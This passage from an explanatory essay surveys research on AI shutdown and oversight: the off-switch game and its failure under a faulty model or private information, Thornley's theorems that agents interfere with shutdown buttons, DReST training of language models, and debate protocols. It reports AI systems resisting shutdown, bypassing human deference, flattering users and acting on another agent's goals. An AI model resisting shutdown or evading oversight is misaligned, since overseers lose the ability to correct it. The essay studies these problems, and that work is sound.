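The gain arises because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but the robot would learn nothing about U from it.

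### When the human makes mistakes

People do not always press the right button. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. The good plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad plan with probability e, so waiting is worth

10 × 0.6 × (1 − e) − 10 × 0.4 × e = 6 − 10e

When the human errs 40% of the time, waiting and acting are both worth 2. The robot does better to bypass the human if the human errs more often than that. The table repeats the calculation for robots that are more confident in the plan.

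| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 75% | 5 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this simple case, the robot defers only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes the choice as depending on the agent's confidence in its own decision and in the human's. A robot that is certain about U has nothing to learn from the human, so it defers only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

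They also study a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the plan rises with its value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human's choices don't depend on the plan's value, S is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. The advantage of waiting is largest when the robot is very unsure and the human chooses well.

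A designer might therefore want to make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the added uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might no longer need the switch.

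### When the robot's model is wrong

The proof assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. Carey (2017) drops that assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The off-switch game is based on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine learns what a person wants from the person's behaviour.

In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the human knows which. A correctly programmed machine follows the human's recommendation. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has put a plus sign where there should be a minus, and the machine believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

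In 5% of cases, the machine has the fault and the risky action is worth −50, which reduces the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2. The average is therefore negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch does not help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty machine is sure that shutting down would be a mistake, even though it is still unsure about something else.

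Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the machine to shut down whenever it is told to. The human can now order the safe action first and shut down any machine that disobeys. A working machine produces 1 and a faulty one 0, so the average is 0.9. This fix works only if the machine cannot avoid situations where the human can switch it off. Carey tries rewarding shutdown, but a large reward makes a working machine shut down too, and a reward that exactly matches what the machine would otherwise expect makes its behaviour depend on tiny gains and losses.

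The earlier theorems still hold for machines whose beliefs about the human's values are correct. Carey objects that people want an off switch for cases in which the designers have made a mistake, so a proof that assumes they have not is least useful in those cases. He found this by putting a single sign error into a small example and calculating the result.

Gathering more data may not correct a faulty machine. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study agents that act rationally on a model of the world that cannot represent the truth. For example, a chatbot that cannot tell approval from accuracy may flatter its users and take their approval as confirmation that it is being accurate.

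### When the machine knows something the human does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot with private information may have reason not to defer to the human, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

The example is an assistant that deletes files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a program written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the program would be worth in each. Not running it is worth 0.

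| Human's system | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks first. A human with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the program is worth −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2. The overall average is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four cases are now worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, and the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best they can do.

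"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" proves that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and that never deferring is optimal if the assistant knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the whole number, the best assistant asks about one type of program and runs the other without asking. The extra information allows a better division of labour, which in this case involves less asking. Letting the two exchange a few messages can also reduce deference, although deferring is optimal again if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed.

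By the game's measure, the human benefits when the assistant acts alone. Garber and colleagues reply that the measure may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximise it could still be worrying. They do not know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. They also keep some of the original game's other idealisations, including a single round and no penalty for asking.

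Their work and Carey's show that the result about deference depends on two assumptions besides a competent human. The machine must have a correct model of what it is uncertain about, and the human must know at least as much as the machine about the decision. Neither assumption is safe for an advanced system, though the second may hold for some decisions.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley started from an agent's preferences instead of its uncertainty. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In "The Shutdown Problem" (2024), he proved that agents meeting some ordinary-looking conditions will often interfere with the button.

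Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six conditions behind the first theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It does not mind if probability moves between results it likes equally.
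- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press an agent's shutdown button. The agent can reduce this chance to 10%, raise it to 90% or leave it alone. If it values staying on at 10 and being off at 4, the expected value is 7 if it leaves the button alone, 9.4 if it makes the press less likely and 4.6 if it makes the press more likely, so it tries to prevent the press. If it valued being off at 10 and staying on at 4, it would try to get the button pressed. Thornley also proved that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button.

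An agent that valued both results at exactly 7 would leave the button alone, but it would start to resist shutdown if staying on became slightly more attractive.

Most models of rational agents assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent, as if it had given each a score. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) points out that all the main theorems about shutdown share this assumption. People's preferences often seem incomplete. Someone who cannot choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds £100 to its offer. Thornley proposes giving AI agents incomplete preferences of this kind about shutdown.

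### Preferences that ignore shutdown

Thornley proposes that the agent have preferences only between outcomes in which it shuts down after the same length of time. It can prefer collecting four coins to collecting two if it shuts down after an hour either way, but it has no preference between shutting down after one hour and shutting down after two, however many coins it collects in each case.

Cullen and colleagues define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and has no preference between them if it chooses at random. The proposed agent therefore picks a length at random, then does as well as it can within that length.

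Outside simple games, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, but it can change the odds. Thornley proved that, with some further conditions, the proposed preferences lead to what he calls neutrality, meaning the agent never gives up anything it values just to make one length more likely than another. The table gives an example.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Average score |
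|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 50% | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Make early shutdown less likely | 10% | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |

An agent that maximises its average score chooses the second option. A neutral agent chooses the first, because it gives a higher score no matter when shutdown comes. Cullen and colleagues compare the neutral agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die. This person may still make plans but will not spend anything on living longer.

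### Training neutral agents

To train agents in this way, researchers use a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. Its basic reward is the share it collects of the coins available in a run of the length it chose. The reward function then multiplies this by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k)

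where i is the number of the current round, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number below 1, such as 0.9. With two lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second round has its reward multiplied by 0.95, while one that switches has it multiplied by 1.05. An agent with a memory could alternate. Without one, the best it can do is choose each length half the time and collect as many coins as possible in either case. The first paper on the method, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proved that this is optimal and trained very simple agents to do it.

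Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on hundreds of small grids and tested them on grids they had not seen. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for both neutrality and usefulness. Usefulness here means the share of available coins collected in a run of the chosen length. On the new grids, the DReST agents were 11% more useful than agents with an ordinary reward function when trained with one algorithm and 18% more useful with another, perhaps because acting at random made them less likely to memorise the training grids.

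*Towards shutdownable agents*, a post on the same project, reports further tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained both on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about runs of definite lengths. They then asked a different sort of question, similar to the example in the table above, in which the model could pay to make early shutdown less likely. *Towards shutdownable agents* gives these results:

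| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The second and third rows matter more because the models had not trained on questions of that kind. The training clearly changed their behaviour in the direction the theory predicts. But a fully neutral agent would never give something up to influence shutdown, and the trained models still assigned a probability of 23% to 30% to doing so. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length. It may have partly learned to avoid anything connected with shutdown, rather than learning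 the preferences Thornley had in mind.

These are small models answering questions about imaginary situations, so the results show only that the preferences can be trained to some extent. A more capable agent might not keep them. The proposal also does not guarantee anything about other agents that a neutral agent might create. The project's reply is that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing.

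### Objections to the proposal

Thorstad argues that the theorem leaves out the most important event, a person asking the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which likes to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. An agent that would rather stay on might likewise change its mind after an urgent request, because the request is evidence that something terrible will happen if it stays on. If it cares about people's wishes, it may also object to ignoring the request, contrary to the sixth condition.

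The first part of this reply uses the reasoning of the off-switch game, so Carey's objection applies to it. The agent will treat the request as evidence of danger only if its model of the world allows for that danger. Thorstad could fairly answer that anyone who expects catastrophe has to show that agents will be that badly mistaken or care that little about what people want. Thornley's theorem does not show either.

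Thorstad's other objection is that agents trained with DReST give up reward. If such an agent could collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, it would still choose the short run half the time and collect about 50 coins on average. The number of coins lost grows without limit as the long run becomes more rewarding, though with two run lengths it never exceeds half of what the agent could have collected. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday idea, but they rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents would remain useful in the wider world, where agents mostly cannot choose how long to run. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely advanced agents are to resist shutdown without such training, which cannot be determined from the theorems.

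Other proposals drop the assumption that an agent can weigh everything on a single scale. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can ensure a full list of desirable shutdown behaviours across a certain class of problems. It suggests separate rewards in a fixed order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a safety requirement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

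### Debate before a weaker judge

An off switch is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposes a way to help people judge questions that are too hard for them to judge alone. Two AI systems train by trying to win debates in which they argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which of them was more truthful and useful.

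Chess shows why this might work. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win from a certain position. The judge cannot check every line of play, but the debaters can play the game, with the one who made the claim taking White. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. The judge needs only to know the rules and watch a single game.

Irving and his co-authors analysed debate using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time and one adviser can solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them, as with a sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can solve problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes working out who wins many board games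 on large boards. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that it is much larger than NP.

The result depends on the debaters being perfect. The judge can be weak because the debaters can do any amount of calculation and so always find the best reply.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The weakness became clear in experiments with human debaters, which Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020. People debated questions such as physics problems before less expert judges. Sometimes a debater gave a long argument for a wrong answer, and the opponent knew it had to contain a mistake but could not find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

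Suppose, for example, that a debater claims a number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each. Quick tests can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The debater argues that no smaller number except 1 divides it, splits the possible divisors into two halves, and claims that neither half contains a divisor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. A perfect opponent would find the factors and win, but one who cannot factor the number and picks a half at random at each step would almost never reach a divisor.

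In this case, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut. The judge also cannot reject every long argument in which someone suspects a mistake, because a dishonest opponent could claim to suspect one in a sound argument. Making the debaters a little better at arithmetic would not help much, because they would still be far from able to find the factors. The perfect debater is therefore a poor guide to very good debaters on questions like this, much as a fluid without viscosity is a poor guide to air.

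### The prover and the estimator

Researchers later tried to prove results about debaters with limited computing power. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described forms of debate in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against a much stronger opponent. But the honest side could still lose to hidden flaws when debaters broke a question into smaller ones. The same three researchers addressed this problem in "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" (2025).

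In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

The new rules require the prover, rather than the estimator, to find the flaw. Suppose the prover offers an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Under the older rules, the estimator would have to point to the false step. Now it can give every step a probability of 99%, which is right on average. To gain an advantage, the prover has to identify a step whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, which it can do no better than the estimator.

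The protocol could be unfair to an honest prover for the same reason. Suppose all 100 steps are true but the estimator again gives each of them 99%. If the conclusion needs every step and the doubts are independent, these estimates imply a probability of only 37% for the conclusion, even though each is almost right. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues therefore assume that arguments are stable, meaning roughly that small errors about the steps do not greatly change the conclusion. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent.

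A conclusion supported by several independent lines of evidence may be stable, because a small doubt about any one of them matters little. A long mathematical proof is not stable if every step is essential and each remains slightly doubtful. The analysis now assumes that the questions under debate have stable arguments, rather than that the debaters are perfect. It is still unknown how many of the questions people would want to settle by debate meet this condition.

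## Whether the physicist's justification carries over to AI

Ashby defended his imaginary machines by pointing to the success of physics, and researchers who study ideal AI agents defend their work the same way. *What's next for the field of agent foundations* describes how early scientists found "pockets of knowability" in a world that seemed too complicated to understand. Some were simple by nature, like the motions of the planets, and others were things people had made simple, like low-friction planes. Scientists started there and worked outwards. Researchers in agent foundations, the field that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and how they reason, hope to start with ideal agents and work outwards too.

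Spelled out, the argument for transferring the physicist's justification to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers can analyse an ideal system exactly.
2. Some route leads from the ideal system to real ones. Real systems may be close to the ideal, they may belong to a class that a theorem covers, or the contrast between ideal and real may explain something, as Fisher's three sexes did.
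3. Researchers can check that the route holds.
4. So the analysis gives them information about real systems.

A physicist who uses a massless spring to understand a watch can justify every step of the method. In AI, exact analysis is usually the easy step, because definitions like AIXI's are precise enough to prove things about. It is harder to get from the idealised system to a real one and to check that the conclusions hold there.

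### What is small in a trained network?

The wave theory of springs shows how the error in the massless formula depends on the ratio of the spring's mass to the load's, and it includes the massless spring as the special case where that ratio is zero. The developers of a neural network know more than the physicist in one respect, because they can read every number in the network and rerun it as often as they like. But they have no established theory with a quantity that measures how far the network is from an ideal agent and gives the ideal agent when set to zero.

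Computing power is the obvious candidate for that quantity. In the usual picture, an agent updates its beliefs perfectly and picks the plan with the highest expected value. Levine calls the unlimited computation this assumes a serious drawback. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions to compare. He also describes a theory from neuroscience that builds in a limit. Its agents, called active predictors, can hold only certain beliefs, and they adopt whichever of these is nearest to the belief an ideal agent would have. Without that restriction, they update exactly as an ideal agent does, so the theory includes ideal updating as a special case, just as the wave theory includes the massless spring.

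A small limit on what a predictor can represent can lead to a large error. Suppose the evidence shows that two doors are either both locked or both open, with equal probability. An ideal agent believes exactly that. A full belief about two doors takes three numbers, but suppose an active predictor has room for only two, a separate probability for each door. The theory's measure of distance gives an infinite penalty to any belief that allows something the ideal belief rules out, such as one door being locked and the other open. The predictor can avoid the penalty only by becoming certain that both doors are locked, or certain that both are open, although each has only a 50% chance of being true.

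So an agent with slightly too little memory won't necessarily behave almost like an ideal one. To apply the theory to a trained network, someone would also have to find out which beliefs that network can hold.

The physicist's justification is even harder to apply to goals. The agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests was not close to the chest opener its designers wanted, and no known quantity measures the gap. Levine writes that a theory able to predict an agent's effective goals from its training would be an important advance, which implies that no such theory exists yet.

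### Perfect fitness and perfect rationality

Nothing can be close to an ideal that makes no sense. In September 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo coined the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset he doubted, in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. (*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute that followed, has "something like" in its title because the participants could not agree on what they disagreed about.)

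Momentum is mass times velocity for any object. Fitness is also indispensable to biologists, but no simple equation gives an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because it depends on the whole body, the genes and the surroundings. Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic and harms it in the Sahara. Ngo suspected that intelligence is messy in the same way. He pointed out that people often use physics as an analogy. Someone who insisted in advance that planets obey a simple rule would have been right, even if they first guessed that orbits were circular. But someone who insisted on a simple rule for what makes people happy, or which start-ups succeed, might spend years on elegant equations that explained nothing.

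Ngo later restated the objection in terms of limits, saying that the real disagreement was about how much people can learn from the extreme case of unlimited intelligence about the AI systems they worry about. One animal can be fitter than another even if there is no such thing as a perfectly fit animal. It is unclear, for example, whether such an animal would live for ever or have infinitely many young. Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by analysing such a creature. He allowed that Thomas Malthus did something a little like it when he studied long-run population growth, but thought that the main insights probably came from observing real organisms.

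This objection works well against perfect agents but less well against theorems about increasingly capable agents. Norton's growing sphere has no limit system either, yet its ratio of area to volume still approaches zero. Similarly, a theorist could prove that a tendency gets stronger as agents become more capable without supposing that a perfect agent exists. The theorist would have to define "more capable" for a series of possible agents, and most work on ideal agents skips that step.

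Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that he thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this made little difference. Fitness is messy, but biologists still needed the theory of evolution, and they have built further theories on it, such as the explanation of why animals help their relatives. He also denied that his field was mainly about perfect rationality. He said it had inherited that idea from decision theory and was trying to take it apart and fit it into the physical world. Logical induction, for instance, was an attempt to describe a reasoner that does not already know everything its axioms imply.

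Ngo answered that if the starting point is incoherent, making it more realistic will not help much. He suggested that if AIXI is not worth studying, a computable version of it probably isn't either. Demski had little enthusiasm for that version, but he thought logical induction was different because making it computable had meant solving new problems. He conceded that it still needs a massive amount of computing power and so remains far from realistic.

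### Building on an imprecise theory

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the trouble would remain even if the theory made sense. A programmer who writes "x + y" can rely on the answer without thinking about the circuits underneath, so programmers can build on each other's work in many layers and eventually produce a search engine. A less precise theory can still help with questions close to it, as when the theory of evolution explains why overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. But Shah doubted that an imprecise theory of rationality could help make advanced AI safe, because it would first have to change how people do machine learning, and the new methods would then have to produce safe advanced systems.

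Suppose each layer of a design works as described 90% of the time, and the layers fail independently. Five layers will then all work only 59% of the time. If each layer instead fails once in a million times, a thousand layers will all work 99.9% of the time.

Another participant in the discussion objected that people have built successfully on much vaguer theories, including theories of management and of liberal government. Shah accepted the examples but said that a company or a constitution is only one step away from the theory behind it. The participant also pointed out that transistors sometimes fail, and computers work anyway because their designers allow for it. If three circuits each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, and the machine uses the majority result, it is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the designer has to know roughly how often the circuits fail and that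 they don't tend to fail together. Shah did not expect theories of rationality to provide error estimates tight enough for this, and noted that theories of why deep learning works on new data mostly don't.

Demski proposed a different source of confidence. People who design secure computer systems look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict attackers exactly. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system actually built. Carey's variant of the off-switch game illustrates why this matters, since one wrong sign in the program undid the guarantee. Shah summarised the disagreement as being about whether a theory of rationality could ever be precise enough to support many layers of further design, and Demski accepted that summary.

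Shah's objection applies mostly to theories that people hope to use as blueprints. A warning needs fewer steps between the theory and its use. Carey went directly from a small model to the advice that designers should not let a machine decide for itself whether to obey its off switch, and that advice is useful even if nobody builds on it.

### Membership and contrast

If real systems belong to the class of agents that a theorem covers, the theorem applies to them without any measure of how close they are to an ideal. The most promising example may be a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, described by Levine, about agents that keep performing well when someone changes their surroundings. A thermostat does not belong to this class. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to a cold room by making it colder. An agent that kept succeeding after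 such changes would have to act as if it knew what causes what, and the theorem shows how to infer that knowledge from its choices.

Suppose a system has to choose one of two drugs for a group of patients, with the goal of curing as many as possible. Drug A cures half of them, and the system is given this figure. Drug B works only for people with a certain gene. Testers vary the share of patients who have the gene, and the system switches from A to B when the share passes 62.5%. At that point it is treating the two drugs as equally effective, so it is acting as if B cures 80% of the people with the gene, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%.

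The system need not be perfect. If B really cures 80% of these patients, a system that always comes within one percentage point of the best possible cure rate will switch somewhere between 61.25% and 63.75%. Testers who assumed it was perfect would then estimate B's success rate at between 78% and 82%. If the system comes within half a point, the possible error is about half as large. The theorem guarantees that, in general, when the system's shortfall is small, the possible error in the recovered knowledge is at most proportional to it. Testers can at least try to measure that shortfall. The massless spring is a trustworthy idealisation because its error shrinks in the same smooth way.

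The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent has to do well across a family of changes, including ones that hide some of its information, and the testers need unlimited exact answers about what it would do. One of Levine's open problems is how many ordinary experiments would be enough. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the world that determine its score, which excludes most of the behaviour that worries people. A companion result covers agents that pursue goals with many steps. Its guaranteed limit on the error shrinks as the number of steps grows, and is half as large for goals of 100 steps as for goals of 25.

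Both the theorem and the example also depend on knowing what the agent wants. Suppose that, unknown to observers, the system values a cure by drug B at only 0.8 of a cure by drug A, perhaps because B is expensive. If it also believed that B cured everyone with the gene, it would switch at the same point. Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goals and its picture of the world from its behaviour, even in principle.

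A less ambitious way to justify an idealised system is to use it as a contrast. AIXI is an ideal agent that sits outside its world, which leads researchers to ask what changes when the agent is inside it. Some of the answers are surprising, such as the agent that reasons itself into taking a $5 note over a larger one. The question is useful even if no real system resembles AIXI. But the contrast can only suggest what to look for, and researchers have to study trained systems to find out whether they ever reason this way.

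### Checking a theory before the system exists

Physicists could check their ideal results against a real watch. Alex Altair works on the mathematics of agents, and people often ask him what experiments he plans. In *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), he explains why he does not attempt an equivalent check. The agents he wants to understand are powerful ones that do not exist yet, and he expects them to be deadly by default, so building one to test a theory would not be worth the danger. He says experiments on current models would be "checking a box on a bureaucratic form", because those models do not show the behaviour he is interested in.

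He argues that his field reverses the usual problem of science. Chemists see what substances do and look for the laws behind it. AI researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules by which networks learn, and want to know what will happen as a result of them. He thinks these researchers don't yet understand the information they already have.

Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation. Once mathematicians had a good definition of computing, they could prove a great deal about it without examining any machine. People designed programming languages capable of expressing any computation before they built computers that could run them, and they worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have discovered the theory of computation if they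 had believed the world depended on it. He doubts Archimedes could have, because Archimedes had too little experience of calculating machines to form the right concepts. He believes people today have had enough experience of agents to form the right concepts of them.

The longest reply to Altair's post disputes both halves of this. Humans are intelligent agents, at least some of the time, and anyone can run cheap experiments on today's AI models. The critic sees no reason to expect a theory of agents that explains neither to be right about the first dangerous AI system, which may be just as muddled inside. The critic also thinks the theory of computation is a misleading precedent, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that did not. Computation may have been unusually easy to define.

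Another commenter answered by listing ideas that began with thinking instead of experiment, including Einstein's ideas about simultaneity, Turing's machines, and Schrödinger's prediction about the structure of the hereditary material. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a rare success can be valuable enough to make up for many failures. The critic replied that these ideas succeeded because people later tested them and rejected others that failed.

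The history of computing supports Altair less than he suggests. He writes that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. One commenter had the impression that Turing's practical work on machines grew out of his theory, and another recalled from a biography that he had designed the theory to settle a problem in pure mathematics. The theory did come before the machines, but anyone could compare its definition of computation with how people had calculated with pencil and paper for centuries. The theories in Altair's other examples could also be checked against evidence. He mentions that nuclear physicists got their first reactions and explosions mostly right, but they had spent years measuring nuclear reactions in laboratories. Cosmologists cannot experiment on the early universe, but they can observe what it left behind.

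Altair does not reject testing altogether. In his replies to critics, he says that he constantly asks whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After a little over three years of work, he did not yet have such a theory, so his own research has not yet shown that anyone can check the step from idealised systems to real ones.

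Some checking has begun. In the discussion of *Agent foundations*, Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on AIXI, reports that he expected language models to imitate Solomonoff's universal method of prediction fairly well without extra training, and that they apparently do. He also cites Peter Bloem's finding that training a model on a similar artificial task makes it better at predicting ordinary text. Wyeth calls the connection very loose. It also concerns only how AIXI predicts, and most of the worrying conclusions come from how it chooses actions.

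In the same discussion, Ngo says that his position has changed dramatically and that he now holds something very close to the realism he once criticised. The evidence about ideal agents still has to be judged independently of his change of mind.

Altair's claim that the relevant agents do not exist has also quickly become outdated. Researchers measure the length of task a model can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Levine reports that for software tasks this length rose from seconds in 2019 to about 16 hours by May 2026. He adds that in the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of AI agents took up a goal that another AI agent, not a human, had given them. These may not be the agents Altair has in mind, but a theory of agency should help us understand them.

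### What behaviour in one setting reveals about another

Testing current systems also has a limit, which Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out exactly in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They asked what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new setting from its choices in a familiar one. They made generous assumptions: the agent always does what it believes is best, the observer knows the agent's goal, and the agent is right about the effects of its actions in the familiar setting.

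In one example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients who have healthy blood pressure, A works for half and B for everyone. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for one patient in three. The system has all this information and chooses B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

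An observer cannot tell from the system's past choices whether it will choose A or B. B has always done better in patients with healthy blood pressure, but 60% of the new patients have healthy blood pressure only because of the drug, and neither the system nor the observer has seen how such people respond. If the system believes that all of them would respond to A and none to B, it will expect A to work for 80% of patients and B for 40%. If it believes the reverse, it will expect B to work for everyone and A for only 20%. Its past choices are consistent with both beliefs.

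The observer could be sure that the system would not choose A if more than two-thirds of the original patients had already had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates, because the unfamiliar group would then be too small to reverse the result. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when a choice can be ruled out in this way. They also show that watching the system in several different settings narrows the possibilities.

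They then relaxed their assumptions one at a time. In the original example, the system could rate A ahead by as much as 40 percentage points, or B by as much as 80. If the system's beliefs about the familiar setting can be slightly wrong, by up to 10% on a standard measure, these figures grow to about 55 and 88. If it is pursuing its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure is good, they are at most 64 and 82. The conclusions therefore weaken gradually under these changes. But if the system learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not what, no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice.

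These results support both Altair and his critic in part. The critic is right that people can test current models, and the results will constrain theories. But the most important case is one in which a system could take control and get away with it, and tests that don't give it that chance may reveal little about what it would do if it had one. Altair's approach also has a limit. If an agent's behaviour fits several possible models of the world, a theory can rule some of them out only by adding an assumption about the agent's internal workings, and someone will have to check that assumption too, perhaps by examining the network itself. Bellot and colleagues similarly conclude that safety may depend on designing or discovering the models of the world that AI systems use.

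### Whether the theory can arrive in time

A correct, relevant and checkable theory can still come too late. Engineers needed 45 years to get from Shannon's theorem to codes that nearly reached his limit, and 47 to get from his description of perfect chess to Deep Blue. Levine says the length of tasks that AI systems can handle has doubled about every seven months over the long run, and faster recently. Even at the slower rate, those tasks would have become about 35 times longer during three years of Altair's research.

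The best-documented argument about timing concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded and where Demski and Garrabrant did much of their work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had its technical advisers and outside academics review some of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that MIRI's research agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other work the funder could support. It called the second judgement particularly tentative and gave MIRI a grant anyway. In 2017 it gave MIRI a larger grant, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of logical induction.

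Daniel Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, said in 2017 that he thought MIRI's theoretical work was unlikely to apply to the advanced systems people were going to build. He noted that few AI researchers favoured it, and he thought teaching AI systems to reason by learning from people was more promising. His doubt is partly about the approach and partly about timing, since a theory of how to design an agent from first principles is of little use to companies that have already decided to train one.

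Shah listed three things that someone had to believe to think MIRI's research was a good way to reduce risk: that there is more to learn about ideal agents, that learning it would help people build AI systems they understand better, and that this could happen soon enough to affect real systems. He agreed with the first, partly agreed with the second and rejected the third. Demski replied that his own view was closest to a gloomier one, in which the existing way of building AI was so unlikely to end well that a long shot was worth taking. He said people might create very capable systems without understanding them, but could not be confident of making them safe.

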